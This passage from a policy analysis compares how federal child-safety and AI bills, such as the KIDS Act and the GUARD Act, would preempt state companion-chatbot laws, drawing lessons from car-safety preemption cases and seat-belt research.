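Representative Erin Houchin, who supports the draft, said it preserves "the ability of states and parents to protect children", according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). The sponsors could make that more certain by naming chatbot laws among those the bill preserves. Their published lists of affected state laws include no chatbot law, but a court would give the statute's text far more weight than those lists.

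House Democrats' own AI commission opposed the draft within hours, and Bullock noted that neither sponsor appeared to have the backing of party leaders.

### The Senate negotiations

Cruz, Senate majority leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were meanwhile negotiating a separate bill. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays reporting by Reuters, the draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in court.

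The draft would also override state AI laws, but no one had published its text by mid-September, so its effect on chatbot laws was unknown. A preemption clause limited to catastrophic risks would leave nearly all chatbot laws in force. A clause covering state AI laws generally could replace them with a duty of care unrelated to companionship or suicide.

The senators disagreed over who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test models. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported that they also disagreed over how far the bill should go. Cruz had already cancelled a committee vote before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety legislation. That separate effort includes chatbot bills such as the KIDS and GUARD Acts.

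By late September the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold that any committee vote would have to wait until the weeks between the election and the new Congress (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). The reported disagreements were mainly about federal power over AI companies, though the dispute over preemption may have made agreement harder.

### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. According to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), they plan to introduce many AI bills, a sharp change from the Republican-led Congress, which focused on promoting AI.

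A Democratic majority makes a broad moratorium unlikely, but it does not rule out preemption. Trahan, who accepted a three-year bar on some state laws in June, argued after the election that Democrats cannot wait until 2028 to deliver AI safeguards (Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*). A bargain could still pair stronger federal rules with limits on the states.

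Democrats will probably need such a bargain. On the morning after the vote, Hashim (2026) estimated in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that they might hold as many as 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. That would be short of the 60 senators needed to end a filibuster and well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to favour lighter regulation. The threat could just as easily result in no law, which would leave the state chatbot laws in force.

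In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) also expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the election, though the new Congress could bring a federal standard. Each federal attempt has alarmed state lawmakers, and Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) described them as "on edge" over the June draft. They have still regulated chatbots. California enacted SB 1119 while the Senate was negotiating, and Colorado kept its companion chatbot act after giving up its broad discrimination law under federal pressure.

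## Federal chatbot bills and what each would leave to the states

Since late 2025, members of Congress have also written bills specifically about chatbots, mostly to protect children. None had become law by mid-November 2026. The main bills would all require a chatbot to tell a child that it is software, but they differ widely in how much regulation they would let states add.

### What the bills would require

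The main House proposal, the *Safeguarding Adolescents From Exploitative BOTs Act* (2025), or SAFE BOTs Act, began as a discussion draft from Representative Erin Houchin. House Republicans later added a revised version to the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act (KIDS Act), a package that also covers social media, video games, pornography sites and children's data.

In the Senate, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the GUARD Act with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and other senators from both parties. The Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0 and reported a rewritten text in May (U.S. Senate, *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025*, 2026).

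| | KIDS Act, as the House passed it | GUARD Act, as the committee reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Users protected | Under 17, if the operator knew or should have known | Everyone for notices; under 18 for the ban |
| Notice that the chatbot is AI | At the first interaction and when the user asks | At the start of every conversation |
| Suicide | Hotline details when the user raises it | Fines for knowingly or recklessly offering a chatbot that induces minors to attempt it |
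| Breaks | Advice to take one after three hours | None |
| Companion chatbots for minors | Allowed | Banned, with age verification |
| Claims to be a licensed professional | Banned when speaking to minors | Banned for all users |
| Enforcement | Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general | US attorney general and state attorneys general |

The KIDS Act would let a 15-year-old keep using a romantic companion chatbot, but she would get a notice, a hotline number if she mentioned suicide, and a suggestion to take a break after three hours. The GUARD Act would require the operator to verify her age and bar her from using the companion. Neither bill would let her family sue under the federal statute.

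The GUARD Act's ban could reach further than its sponsors expect. As introduced, it applied to chatbots designed to simulate friendship or therapy. Under the committee's version, which is based on behaviour, a chatbot can qualify if it simulates emotional interaction and "engages in interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user". ChatGPT might meet that test when a teenager confides in it, so a cautious operator might exclude minors from general assistants too.

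The Senate Commerce Committee's package of bills would instead require AI companies to create "family accounts" through which parents can manage a child's use of chatbots, as Birnbaum (2026) reported in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*. Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, also have a chatbot bill, and the SAFE KIDS Act (S. 4855) is another.

Most of these duties are less demanding than those in the newest state laws. The KIDS Act would change little for children in Washington State, where the law requires a reminder every hour, but more for children in the 38 states without a companion chatbot law. It would also cover almost any chatbot marketed to consumers, including homework helpers that New York's law does not cover.

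### How the KIDS Act moved towards a floor

The House clause on state chatbot law went through three versions in seven months.

The November 2025 draft would have barred states from enforcing any law that "covers a matter described in" its list of duties. This test depended on what the state law covered, whereas the clause in *Easterwood*, the train-speed case, depended on how thoroughly federal rules covered the subject. Washington could not have enforced its hourly notice for minors, even though its rule is stricter, because the draft also dealt with notices.

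The draft had no savings clause either, and it barred any state "requirement", a word that can include lawsuits. OpenAI could have argued that the draft preempted part of the Raines' suit.

The committee's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7757* (2026), was much narrower. It displaced a state chatbot law only if the law "conflicts with this title", and it preserved tort and product liability law, criminal law, and consumer-protection laws of general applicability. It left open whether a stricter state rule counts as a conflict.

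The Energy and Commerce Committee approved the package 28–24 on March 5, 2026, with every Democrat opposed. They objected that it would limit states' ability to pass stronger laws, according to Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package*. Their objection applied most strongly to other parts of the package. One clause would have stopped states from requiring pornography sites to check ages, and another would have barred state laws on the safeguards video-game companies must offer.

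State officials of both parties also objected. In February, 40 attorneys general opposed a similar clause in an earlier House bill on social media, according to Kelley Drye's *40 State AGs Urge Congress to Adopt Senate KOSA Bill*. The Washington State Office of the Attorney General announced that a bipartisan coalition opposed the KIDS Act, partly because of its effect on state chatbot laws. Texas lawmakers wrote to their Republican senators in March. In *Letter to Senator Cornyn & Senator Cruz* (2026), they conceded that the exceptions would preserve some parents' lawsuits but argued that states must also be able to pass new laws.

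Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House committee, and Frank Pallone, its senior Democrat, released a revised text on June 22 after what the law firm Pillsbury describes as months of negotiation. Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026) reported that the changes were meant to address Democratic concerns about privacy and state laws. The House passed the bill 267–117 on June 29 under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority.

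The KIDS Act, as passed by the House and printed in the Congressional Record (2026), displaces state law "only to the extent" that it conflicts with the Act. It exempts state law on contract, tort or product liability and any state law that "provides greater protection to minors". This clause covers the whole package, replacing the broader clauses on pornography sites and video games. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) interprets the result as a "federal floor". According to Crowell's *House Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online Safety Bill, But Senate Showdown Looms*, the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group that often opposes limits on online speech, called the clause "appropriately narrow".

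Under the March version, a company had duties only if it actually knew that a user was a minor or deliberately avoided finding out. The trial lawyers' association AAJ (2026) argued that this standard clashed with state laws that hold companies responsible for what they should have known. The revised chatbot rules also use a "should have known" standard. The Congressional Research Service expects courts to ask what a reasonably diligent company would have learned.

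The June text leaves some doubt about the floor because it dropped the express exceptions for criminal law and general consumer protection. The states suing OpenAI rely heavily on consumer-protection statutes. Their suits would survive unless they conflicted with the Act, which is unlikely, and Pallone told the House that the sponsors meant such suits to continue. Restoring the consumer-protection exception would still be safer than relying on his statement.

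It may also be hard to tell which of two rules protects children more. Colorado requires operators to estimate users' ages, and an operator could argue that this exposes children to more data collection. The KIDS Act provides that it does not require companies to collect new information about age. Colorado would probably win, because not requiring companies to collect this information is different from forbidding them to collect it.

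### Whether families could still sue

Several senators say the House bill would block lawsuits despite these changes. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, cited a California case at the committee's *Virtual Presser on Kids Online Safety* (2026) on June 26, four days after the revision. The jury had found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features and ordered them to pay $3 million. Under the bill, Cantwell said, the companies would argue that such a case was preempted, and a judge could have stopped it before trial.

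The preemption clause resembles the one in the Senate's bill, the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), according to Broadband Breakfast's *Democratic Senators Oppose 'Weak' House Kids Online Safety Act*. Cantwell and Blumenthal were worried about other language. The March text said that nothing in its main section on social media could be read to "impose a duty of care" on a platform, and critics were still attacking such a disclaimer in June. Because a negligence suit requires a duty of care, a platform could argue that Congress had decided it owed children none, which would leave the exception for tort law with nothing to protect. AAJ had made the same argument about the March version.

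This argument is weak against the bill that passed, because a provision that a federal section creates no duty of care does not stop a state from imposing one. The Act also bars construing it to preempt state tort or product liability law. Pallone told the House that states could enforce their own duties of care and that suits against social media companies and chatbot providers could continue.

The argument is even weaker for chatbots. The disclaimer in the March text covered platforms whose main purpose is sharing users' content, and the chatbot rules contain nothing like it. An app built around characters that users create and share might count as such a platform, but ChatGPT in ordinary use would not, so the Raines' suit would very likely survive.

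But Cantwell is right that companies would raise the defence. A family might spend a year defeating it before a jury heard any evidence. Congress could prevent this with one sentence stating that the disclaimer does not affect duties under state law. Even in a suit that was not preempted, an operator might also cite its compliance with the federal notice rules as evidence that it had acted reasonably.

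In the *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act*, KOSA's sponsors also criticised the House for removing the federal duty of care from their bill. A family in a state with weak negligence law would gain less from the House version, whatever happened to suits in other states.

### Two state laws under each bill

The table shows how each bill would affect Washington's private right of action and Connecticut's ban on offering minors chatbots that are foreseeably capable of certain harmful interactions.

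| Federal text | Washington's private right of action | Connecticut's bar |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE BOTs draft, November 2025 | Displaced for notices and crisis referrals to minors, which the draft also covers | Uncertain: displaced only where the harm is also on the federal list |
| KIDS Act, March 2026 | Uncertain: an operator can obey both laws, but the text does not expressly protect stricter rules | Uncertain: it might obstruct a federal law that assumes minors will use chatbots |
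| KIDS Act, June 2026 | Preserved: it gives minors greater protection | Preserved: it gives minors greater protection |
| GUARD Act, May 2026 | Preserved: no clause displaces state law | Preserved: the federal bill also bans companions for minors |
| Cruz–Schatz bill | Uncertain: depends on the wording of any clause on state law | Uncertain: same reason |
| SAFE KIDS Act (S. 4855) | Uncertain: depends on the wording of any clause on state law | Uncertain: same reason |

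The November draft would have blocked only some claims in a Washington lawsuit. A family could not have sued over an operator's failure to give their child an hourly notice, but they probably could still have sued over a chatbot cultivating a romantic bond with the child, because the draft did not address romance. An adult's claim over a missing notice might also have survived, because the draft's duties concerned only minors.

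The March text is harder to apply. An operator could obey both laws by giving Washington's hourly notice and also advising a break after three hours. The operator might still argue that private lawsuits would interfere with Congress's choice of public enforcement. Washington could answer that the text preserved consumer-protection law. However, that exception covered only generally applicable laws, and the duties in question come from a chatbot statute.

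The operator would have a better argument against Connecticut. Every chatbot duty in the March text concerns what happens while a minor is using the product, so a court could decide that a state law effectively closing most chatbots to minors frustrated the federal plan. The June text would remove this objection by letting states keep laws that protect minors more than federal law does, even laws that keep minors off chatbots.

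The GUARD Act's savings clause would leave in force any state law "at least as protective of users" as the federal one, but the bill does not make clear whether a court should compare whole statutes or single rules. Unlike the GUARD Act, Washington's law allows minors to use companion chatbots, but it also lets injured users sue. If a court found Washington's law weaker overall, the savings clause would not protect it. The law would probably stand anyway, because the bill has no clause displacing weaker state laws and an operator can obey both laws.

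The same clause mentions only a "State law or regulation". In *Sprietsma*, a boat-safety case, the Supreme Court held that similar words did not cover lawsuits under judge-made law. A negligence suit might therefore fall outside the savings clause, though nothing in the GUARD Act would displace it. Naming such suits, as the KIDS Act does, would settle the point.

If the Cruz–Schatz bill and the SAFE KIDS Act did not mention state law, ordinary conflict preemption would apply, and both state rules would probably survive because an operator can give parents control over an account and still face suits in Washington. A clause like the one in the November draft would be much more damaging to state rules. Combined with a federal duty to offer family accounts, it could displace California's stricter parental controls.

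A state law that survives preemption could still be unconstitutional. The Congressional Research Service notes that some courts have applied the strictest First Amendment test to limits on minors' access to online platforms. Operators could argue that the same test applies to both Connecticut's bar and the GUARD Act's ban.

### Adults, AI therapy and other gaps

The chatbot rules in the KIDS Act protect only minors, defined as people under 17, so they exclude 17-year-olds as well as adults. Under the bill, Stein-Erik Soelberg, an adult who killed his mother and himself after long use of ChatGPT, would not have received a notice or a hotline number.

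The GUARD Act would give adults a notice at the start of each conversation, but the committee removed two other protections for them. The introduced bill required a reminder every 30 minutes and imposed fines for knowingly or recklessly offering a chatbot that encouraged anyone's suicide. The reported bill drops the reminder and limits the fines to cases involving minors.

State rules for adults would survive under both bills. New York could still require its three-hour reminder for every user. The KIDS Act's exception for stricter laws refers only to minors, but a rule for adults would be unlikely to conflict with chatbot duties that do not apply to adults.

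Neither bill would ban AI therapy. Under the KIDS Act, a chatbot could try to treat a child's depression as long as it did not claim to be a licensed professional. Illinois's ban on AI therapy would not conflict with that rule and would stay in force. The November draft would have been more disruptive because it addressed the same subject as laws in Nevada and Tennessee, which restrict claims that an AI system is a professional. It could have displaced those states' rules for minors.

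The GUARD Act would leave in place state laws that permit mental-health chatbots, but it would make those permissions much less useful. It would require every chatbot to tell users that it does not provide medical or psychological services and that they should consult a licensed professional. A company that lawfully offered an AI therapist in Utah would have to deny that it was offering therapy. A chatbot that the FDA had authorised to treat depression, which Vermont and Rhode Island allow, would have to give the same notice. Congress could exempt products that a state or the FDA has approved.

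Both bills also omit much of what the newer state laws target, including flattery and emotional dependence. The GUARD Act partly addresses this by banning AI companions for minors, but a chatbot outside its definition of a companion could still flatter a child. The KIDS Act also has a gap for text-only sexual role-play. The March version required policies on sexual material but defined it as visual. The June version refers to "sexual exploitation and abuse", which it defines by a list of federal crimes such as child pornography and enticement. A chatbot's erotic messages to a teenager might fit neither definition. Washington's rule on "suggestive dialogue" would fill that gap for minors in the state, and the June version would leave that rule in place.

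The KIDS Act would order the National Institutes of Health to conduct a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health, including loneliness and suicidal thoughts. Researchers could compare children in states with different rules, but not if Congress had already made the rules uniform.

### Trading AI preemption for child safety

The wording of a child safety bill might matter less if Congress passed a separate AI law. On June 10, Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* that the administration was negotiating to block state AI laws. In return, it would support KOSA, federal age verification and the NO FAKES Act, a bill against unauthorised digital copies of people's voices and likenesses. Free-speech groups objected to the proposal.

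Marsha Blackburn, KOSA's Republican sponsor, was working with the White House on such a deal but insisted that any law include a duty of care, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). Cantwell opposed linking child safety to "bad AI policy". Zweifel-Keegan wrote in *Unpacking the scope of the KIDS Act* that House leaders expected the White House to support that bill, possibly in exchange for backing an AI preemption bill later.

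A later bill could override the KIDS Act's exception for stricter state laws, which limits only how courts may interpret "this Act". If Congress then barred states from regulating AI systems, that ban could preempt Washington's chatbot law even if the KIDS Act did not. State officials who accepted the KIDS Act as a floor would need the same exception written into any AI preemption law.

The trade could help children in states that have done little, because a federal duty of care would protect them immediately, while their own legislatures might take years to act. Adults would fare worse. They would gain almost nothing from the child safety bills and could lose Illinois's limits on AI therapy or New York's reminders. Their losses would depend on which state laws Congress blocked. If it blocked only state rules on model development, as the Great American AI Act would, most of those protections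 would remain.

*Kids safety package wins House approval* (2026) reported that, by the time the House voted, the House and Senate were deadlocked over which child safety bill to pass and whether it should block or replace some state AI laws.

### The August votes and the defence bill

On August 5, the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved its own package of four proposals on addictive design and chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. One of them, KOSA, can now go to the full Senate (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). It would require platforms to use "reasonable care" to prevent certain harms to minors when designing features. The Senate passed an earlier version 91–3 in 2024, but it never became law.

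Supporters then looked to the annual defence policy bill, which Congress almost always passes and members often use to carry unrelated measures. By November 17, a set of amendments to the Senate's defence bill included a proposal from Hawley and Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, to let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly facilitated the abuse (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). Mollenkamp mentions no chatbot bill among the amendments.

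Another bill Hawley and Durbin introduced that week could matter more to chatbot cases. It would stop companies from using agreements signed in advance to force cases about minors harmed online into private arbitration. States can do little about such agreements, because the Federal Arbitration Act preempts state rules that single them out. An operator whose terms of use require arbitration could keep a Washington family out of court even though state law gives the family a right to sue. Myriam Gilles, a law professor, told senators that such a right exists "in name only".

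Sponsors will have to reintroduce any of these bills that has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Pallone and Cantwell are then in line to lead the two commerce committees. Both want states to keep stronger laws, but they disagree about whether the House text would let families sue.

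## Car safety: federal standards alongside state law

On March 5, 2026, the day a House committee approved the KIDS Act, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged the committee to set a single national standard for children's online safety. *Comments on COPPA KOSA Markup* (2026), the Chamber's letter, cites federal car safety standards as a precedent. Congress made those standards uniform, but it also left the states in charge of drivers and let injured people keep suing manufacturers. The letter cites the provisions on uniformity but not the one on lawsuits.

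### Who regulates what

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 required the Secretary of Transportation to set minimum safety standards for vehicles. Each standard must be practicable, meet a safety need and be "stated in objective terms", so that a regulator can test whether a car complies. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, now writes and enforces the standards. States regulate the people in the car by licensing drivers, setting speed limits and requiring seat belt use.

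The act's preemption clause, now in the U.S. Code's *Relationship to other laws*, applies only where a federal standard is in effect. A state may then regulate the "same aspect of performance" only with an identical standard. The state can enforce that standard too, without giving manufacturers a second rule to follow. It may also require safer cars for its own fleet. Under a savings clause, complying with a federal standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law". Courts can therefore usually hold manufacturers to a stricter standard than the federal one, which state legislatures cannot do.

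If Congress used the same wording for chatbots, a federal standard requiring a notice at the start of each conversation would displace Washington State's hourly reminder, because both concern notices. Washington's rule against romantic role-play with minors would stay in force until a federal regulator adopted a standard on that subject. Families could generally still sue over either subject.

### When a federal choice blocks a lawsuit

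In 1992, Alexis Geier drove a 1987 Honda Accord into a tree and was seriously injured despite wearing her seat belt. The car had no airbag, and she and her parents sued Honda for negligent and defective design. When Honda built the car, a federal rule called Standard 208 required manufacturers to put passive restraints, which work without any action by the occupant, in only 10 percent of their new cars. Manufacturers could choose airbags, automatic belts or another device. Honda had met the quota with other models.

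The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for Honda in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). Justice Breyer's majority held that the preemption clause did not cover the suit, because the savings clause implies that some common-law suits will survive. But it also held that the savings clause only stops a manufacturer from arguing that compliance with a federal standard automatically protects it, and does not save a suit that conflicts with such a standard. The majority found that this suit did conflict, under the doctrine of obstacle preemption.

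The conflict came from the regulators' reasons for offering a choice. In the early 1970s, many manufacturers installed a device that kept a car from starting until its occupants buckled up. The public hated it, and in 1974 Congress barred regulators from requiring it. When Secretary of Transportation Elizabeth Dole revised Standard 208 in 1984, only about one front-seat occupant in eight wore a manual belt. She decided against requiring airbags in all cars partly because she feared another backlash. Airbags would also add about $320 to the price of a car and could injure children. By April 2000, regulators had confirmed 158 deaths caused by airbags.

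Dole wanted a mix of devices, introduced gradually, so that manufacturers could improve them and regulators could compare how well they worked. A legal duty to put an airbag in every car like Geier's would have defeated that plan.

Justice Stevens, writing for the four dissenters, answered that the suit would not have frustrated Dole's aims, because Standard 208 set no limit on airbags and gave manufacturers extra credit for installing them. The majority replied that a limit was unnecessary because manufacturers were likely to install too few airbags. That reply arguably supports the dissent, since lawsuits that pushed manufacturers towards airbags could have produced a more varied mix of safety devices.

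Eleven years after *Geier*, the Supreme Court let a similar suit proceed. In 2002, another vehicle hit the Williamson family's 1993 Mazda minivan head on. Thanh Williamson, who was sitting in a rear aisle seat with only a lap belt, died. Delbert and Alexa Williamson were wearing lap-and-shoulder belts and lived. A later version of Standard 208 had let manufacturers install either kind of belt in that seat, and the California courts had dismissed the family's suit because of *Geier*.

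All eight participating justices voted to reverse in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America, Inc.* (2011). In 1989, regulators thought that shoulder belts were safer and that the public would accept them, and they were not seeking a mix of devices. They allowed lap belts in inner rear seats mainly because they thought requiring shoulder belts there would cost too much for the benefit. Breyer, again writing for the majority, noted that most safety rules involve a similar judgement about cost, and that nearly every federal minimum would become a maximum if such a judgement were enough to block lawsuits.

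Courts distinguish the two cases by asking whether keeping the options open was itself a significant aim of the federal rule. Justice Sotomayor stated the test more precisely in a concurrence, writing that the regulator's goal must depend on companies having a choice. Courts look for that goal in the rule's history, the agency's explanation at the time and the government's current view. The government supported preemption in *Geier* but opposed it in *Williamson*.

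Justice Thomas agreed that the Williamsons could sue, but would have relied on the savings clause alone. He objected that the majority gave legal force to the "unenacted hopes and dreams" of a government department. His criticism has some merit. Both versions of the rule offered manufacturers a choice and only the reasons behind it differed, so a family may have to search decades-old rulemaking records to find out whether it can sue.

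The same problem could arise with chatbots. Suppose a federal agency let operators respond to a suicidal user by showing a hotline number, connecting the user to a counsellor or ending the conversation. The Raines argue that ChatGPT should have ended its conversation with their son. If the agency had allowed several responses to compare them, a court could dismiss that claim under *Geier*. If its only reason for allowing hotline numbers was that counsellors are expensive, the claim would probably survive under *Williamson*.

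Congress can prevent this uncertainty. The majority in *Geier* accepted that Congress could preserve even suits that conflict with a federal standard, but found no sign that Congress had done so for cars. The KIDS Act goes further than the car statute because it bars courts from reading it to preempt state tort or product liability law.

### A federal rule that depended on the states

Dole also let the states end her restraint requirement, which would lapse if the Secretary determined by April 1, 1989 that state seat-belt laws meeting federal criteria covered at least two-thirds of the population, according to a letter from NHTSA's chief counsel, Rice (1990). (The *Geier* opinion describes the threshold as two-thirds of the states, but the rule used population.) Regulators believed ordinary belts, if worn, would protect people about as well as passive restraints at much lower cost.

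The condition gave car manufacturers a strong reason to support belt laws, and executives from General Motors and Chrysler lobbied state legislators for them. *FMVSS Interpretation* (Jones, 1988), another letter from NHTSA's chief counsel, reported that 32 states and the District of Columbia had belt laws by March 1988. But the terms of California's and the District's laws prevented them from counting towards the threshold. The Secretary put off judging the others because he did not want to discourage more states from acting. No Secretary ever made the determination, so the restraint requirement took effect for all new cars built from September 1989.

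The country therefore got both state belt laws and a federal airbag requirement. Belt use rose from 14 percent in 1984 to 42 percent in 1987 as 31 states passed laws, according to federal figures. Congress amended the act in 1991, and regulators then required airbags in all new cars from the 1998 model year. Alongside the airbag requirement, the U.S. Code's *Automatic occupant crash protection and seat belt use* still records Congress's finding that every state should adopt and enforce a belt law.

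A federal chatbot rule could use a similar condition to encourage states to act. The car example also shows why the condition needs strict criteria, because companies facing a costly federal duty would have good reason to promote the weakest state laws that would cancel it. Chatbot companies already suggest text for state bills.

### What researchers learned about seat-belt laws

New York's seat belt law, the country's first, took effect in January 1985. Most states followed over the next decade, with different rules on enforcement. Primary laws let police stop a driver for not wearing a belt, while secondary laws let them fine the driver only after stopping the car for another offence.

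Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, used these differences to measure the laws' effects. They followed all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997, controlling for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes. Secondary laws raised belt use by about 11 percentage points and primary laws by about 22.

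Cohen and Einav then estimated how belt use affected deaths by looking at the changes in belt use that the laws produced. They did this because a simple comparison of belt use and deaths would mislead. People may buckle up more where driving is dangerous, which makes belts look less protective than they are. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising national use from 68 to 90 percent would save roughly 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, compared with the federal government's estimate of 5,536.

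Cohen and Einav also tested a theory that seat belts make drivers feel safer and so drive less carefully. If that were true, belt use should increase deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but they found no significant evidence that it did.

In *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) repeated the analysis with data up to 2019. They added a newer statistical method because the older one can be biased when a law's effect varies between states or over time. Primary laws were associated with 5 to 9 percent fewer deaths among vehicle occupants. Before states adopted these laws, their death rates had followed much the same trend as those of other states, which makes it more likely that the laws caused the drop.

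Secondary laws did less well. The original data suggested a reduction of about 4 percent, but in some of the newer models the effect was close to zero. Anderson and colleagues also separately measured the effect of upgrading from a secondary to a primary law and found no clear further drop in deaths. The evidence for upgrading is therefore weaker than the results for primary laws alone would suggest.

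### What researchers learned about graduated licensing

Graduated licensing gives teenagers driving privileges in stages. A learner first drives under supervision, then gets an intermediate licence with limits such as a night-time curfew or a ban on teenage passengers, and later a full licence. Florida introduced the first US programme in 1996, and 38 states had one by 2002 (Dee, Grabowski and Morrisey, 2005, *Graduated driver licensing and teen traffic fatalities*).

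Stronger graduated licensing programmes appear to save more lives. *The Strength of Graduated Drivers License Programs and Fatalities among Teen Drivers* compared deaths from 1992 to 2002 under programmes rated by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group. Programmes rated "good" reduced deaths among drivers aged 15 to 17 by 19.4 percent, with a plausible range of 5.9 to 33 percent. Those rated "marginal" had no clear effect on driver deaths. *Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers*, a national study of 1996 to 2007, used drivers aged 30 to 59 as a comparison group to account for other changes in road safety. It found fatal crash rates 30 percent lower under good laws than under poor ones.

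Both results concern drivers under 18, and the benefits may not last. A 2011 study, summarised in *Licensing programs reduce deaths among youngest drivers* from the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health, linked the programmes to 26 percent fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-olds but 12 percent more among 18-year-olds. The medical news site MDedge gave estimated totals since 1996 of 1,348 fewer fatal crashes at 16 and 1,086 more at 18. The increase at 18 would cancel about four-fifths of the gain at 16.

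One possible explanation is that some teenagers wait to get a licence until 18, when most states' restrictions no longer apply, and so miss the supervised practice. But the increase itself is uncertain. The IIHS describes past findings on older teenagers as conflicting, and a conference paper, *Graduated Driver Licensing Laws, Teen Licensure, and Vehicular Fatalities*, found only small effects beyond age 17.

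The same paper compared individual rules. A minimum age of at least 16½ for an intermediate licence reduced deaths by 14.0 percent and the number of licensed teenagers by 34.9 percent, which suggests the rule worked largely by keeping teenagers from driving. Night-time restrictions had no effect on deaths, and required hours of supervised driving were associated with more deaths.

Researchers should check whether chatbot laws similarly delay harm. Connecticut's limits might protect a 16-year-old from a companion chatbot, but she might start using one at 18, when the protections for minors no longer apply. A study that tracked users only through age 17 would miss any later harm.

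### Why a common count of deaths mattered

Most of these studies relied on the Fatality Analysis Reporting System, a federal database of every crash on a public road that leads to a death within 30 days. Because the database uses the same definition for every state, researchers can compare a state that passed a law with one that did not. They can also separate teenagers from older drivers and car occupants from pedestrians. Other records show how many miles people drove, which helps researchers avoid mistaking the effect of increased traffic for a failure of the law.

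Road deaths were also common enough for researchers to detect fairly small effects. Cohen and Einav counted roughly 35,000 deaths a year among vehicle occupants alone. But researchers have not run randomised trials of these laws. *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes*, an overview of earlier reviews, found only observational studies of graduated licensing, so other differences between states could explain part of the results.

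Nobody keeps a comparable count for chatbots. States record suicides, but a death certificate does not show whether the person had been talking to a chatbot. The crisis-referral reports required by California and Washington omit too much to provide such a count.

Chatbot operators could also remove the differences between states that researchers need by following one state's rule nationwide. A Florida licensing rule applies only to new drivers in Florida, so researchers can compare them with teenagers in other states. If an operator shows Washington's hourly reminder to users in every state, researchers will have no comparison group without the reminder.

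Congress could solve the measurement problem without preempting any state law. It could require operators to report their number of users, hours of use and crisis referrals by state and age group, using common definitions. Researchers would still need health records or surveys to find out whether users were better off.

### How far the car model fits chatbots

Companion chatbots have no equivalent of NHTSA. The KIDS Act would rely on the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general, who have experience with deceptive business practices but do not set technical safety standards for chatbots. The Food and Drug Administration has relevant expertise, but it has authority only over chatbots that count as medical devices.

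Testable standards for chatbots are only partly developed. An inspector can easily check whether a notice appears every hour, and researchers have sent chatbots scripted messages about suicide and graded the replies. But a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so a useful standard would have to specify how often the chatbot must respond safely. Many state laws instead require "reasonable" measures, a term that would be hard to call objective.

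A car manufacturer must notify owners of a safety defect and fix it free of charge, and NHTSA can order a recall if the company refuses. Congress has not created a recall system for companion chatbots, although recalls would be easier to carry out for chatbots than for cars because an operator can change or withdraw its product for every user at once. A court can order changes in a particular case, as the judge did in the California stalking suit.

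Some state rules would fit a system that divides responsibility between the product and its use. Illinois restricts how therapists use AI, and Nevada restricts how schools use it for counselling. Those rules govern professionals and institutions, much as traffic law governs drivers, so states could keep them even if federal regulators set standards for the chatbots.

The division works badly for companion chatbots. A state can fine an unbuckled driver without changing the car, but no state fines a 15-year-old for talking to a chatbot for too long. California's SB 1119 will instead limit use through the product, by requiring operators to set a default time limit on a child's sessions. Washington's reminders and its measures against romantic role-play also control how the product behaves. If Congress gave federal regulators sole control over chatbot products, it would displace most of what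 the twelve state laws do.

The Great American AI Act would leave states more room, because it reserves the regulation of model development for the federal government but lets states regulate the chatbots built on those models. Congress could also follow the car statute and preempt a state rule only where a federal standard on the same subject is in effect. States could then keep their rules on emotional dependence, for example, until a federal regulator had developed and tested its own standard. The Chamber's precedent supports that kind of preemption much better than it supports a general ban on state chatbot laws.

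## Tobacco: what a federal warning label displaced

Car manufacturers can seldom defeat a lawsuit just by showing that they met a federal standard. A federal warning label gave cigarette manufacturers more protection, because Congress barred the states from requiring anything further and the companies later used that bar as a defense when smokers sued them.

### The 1965 and 1969 laws

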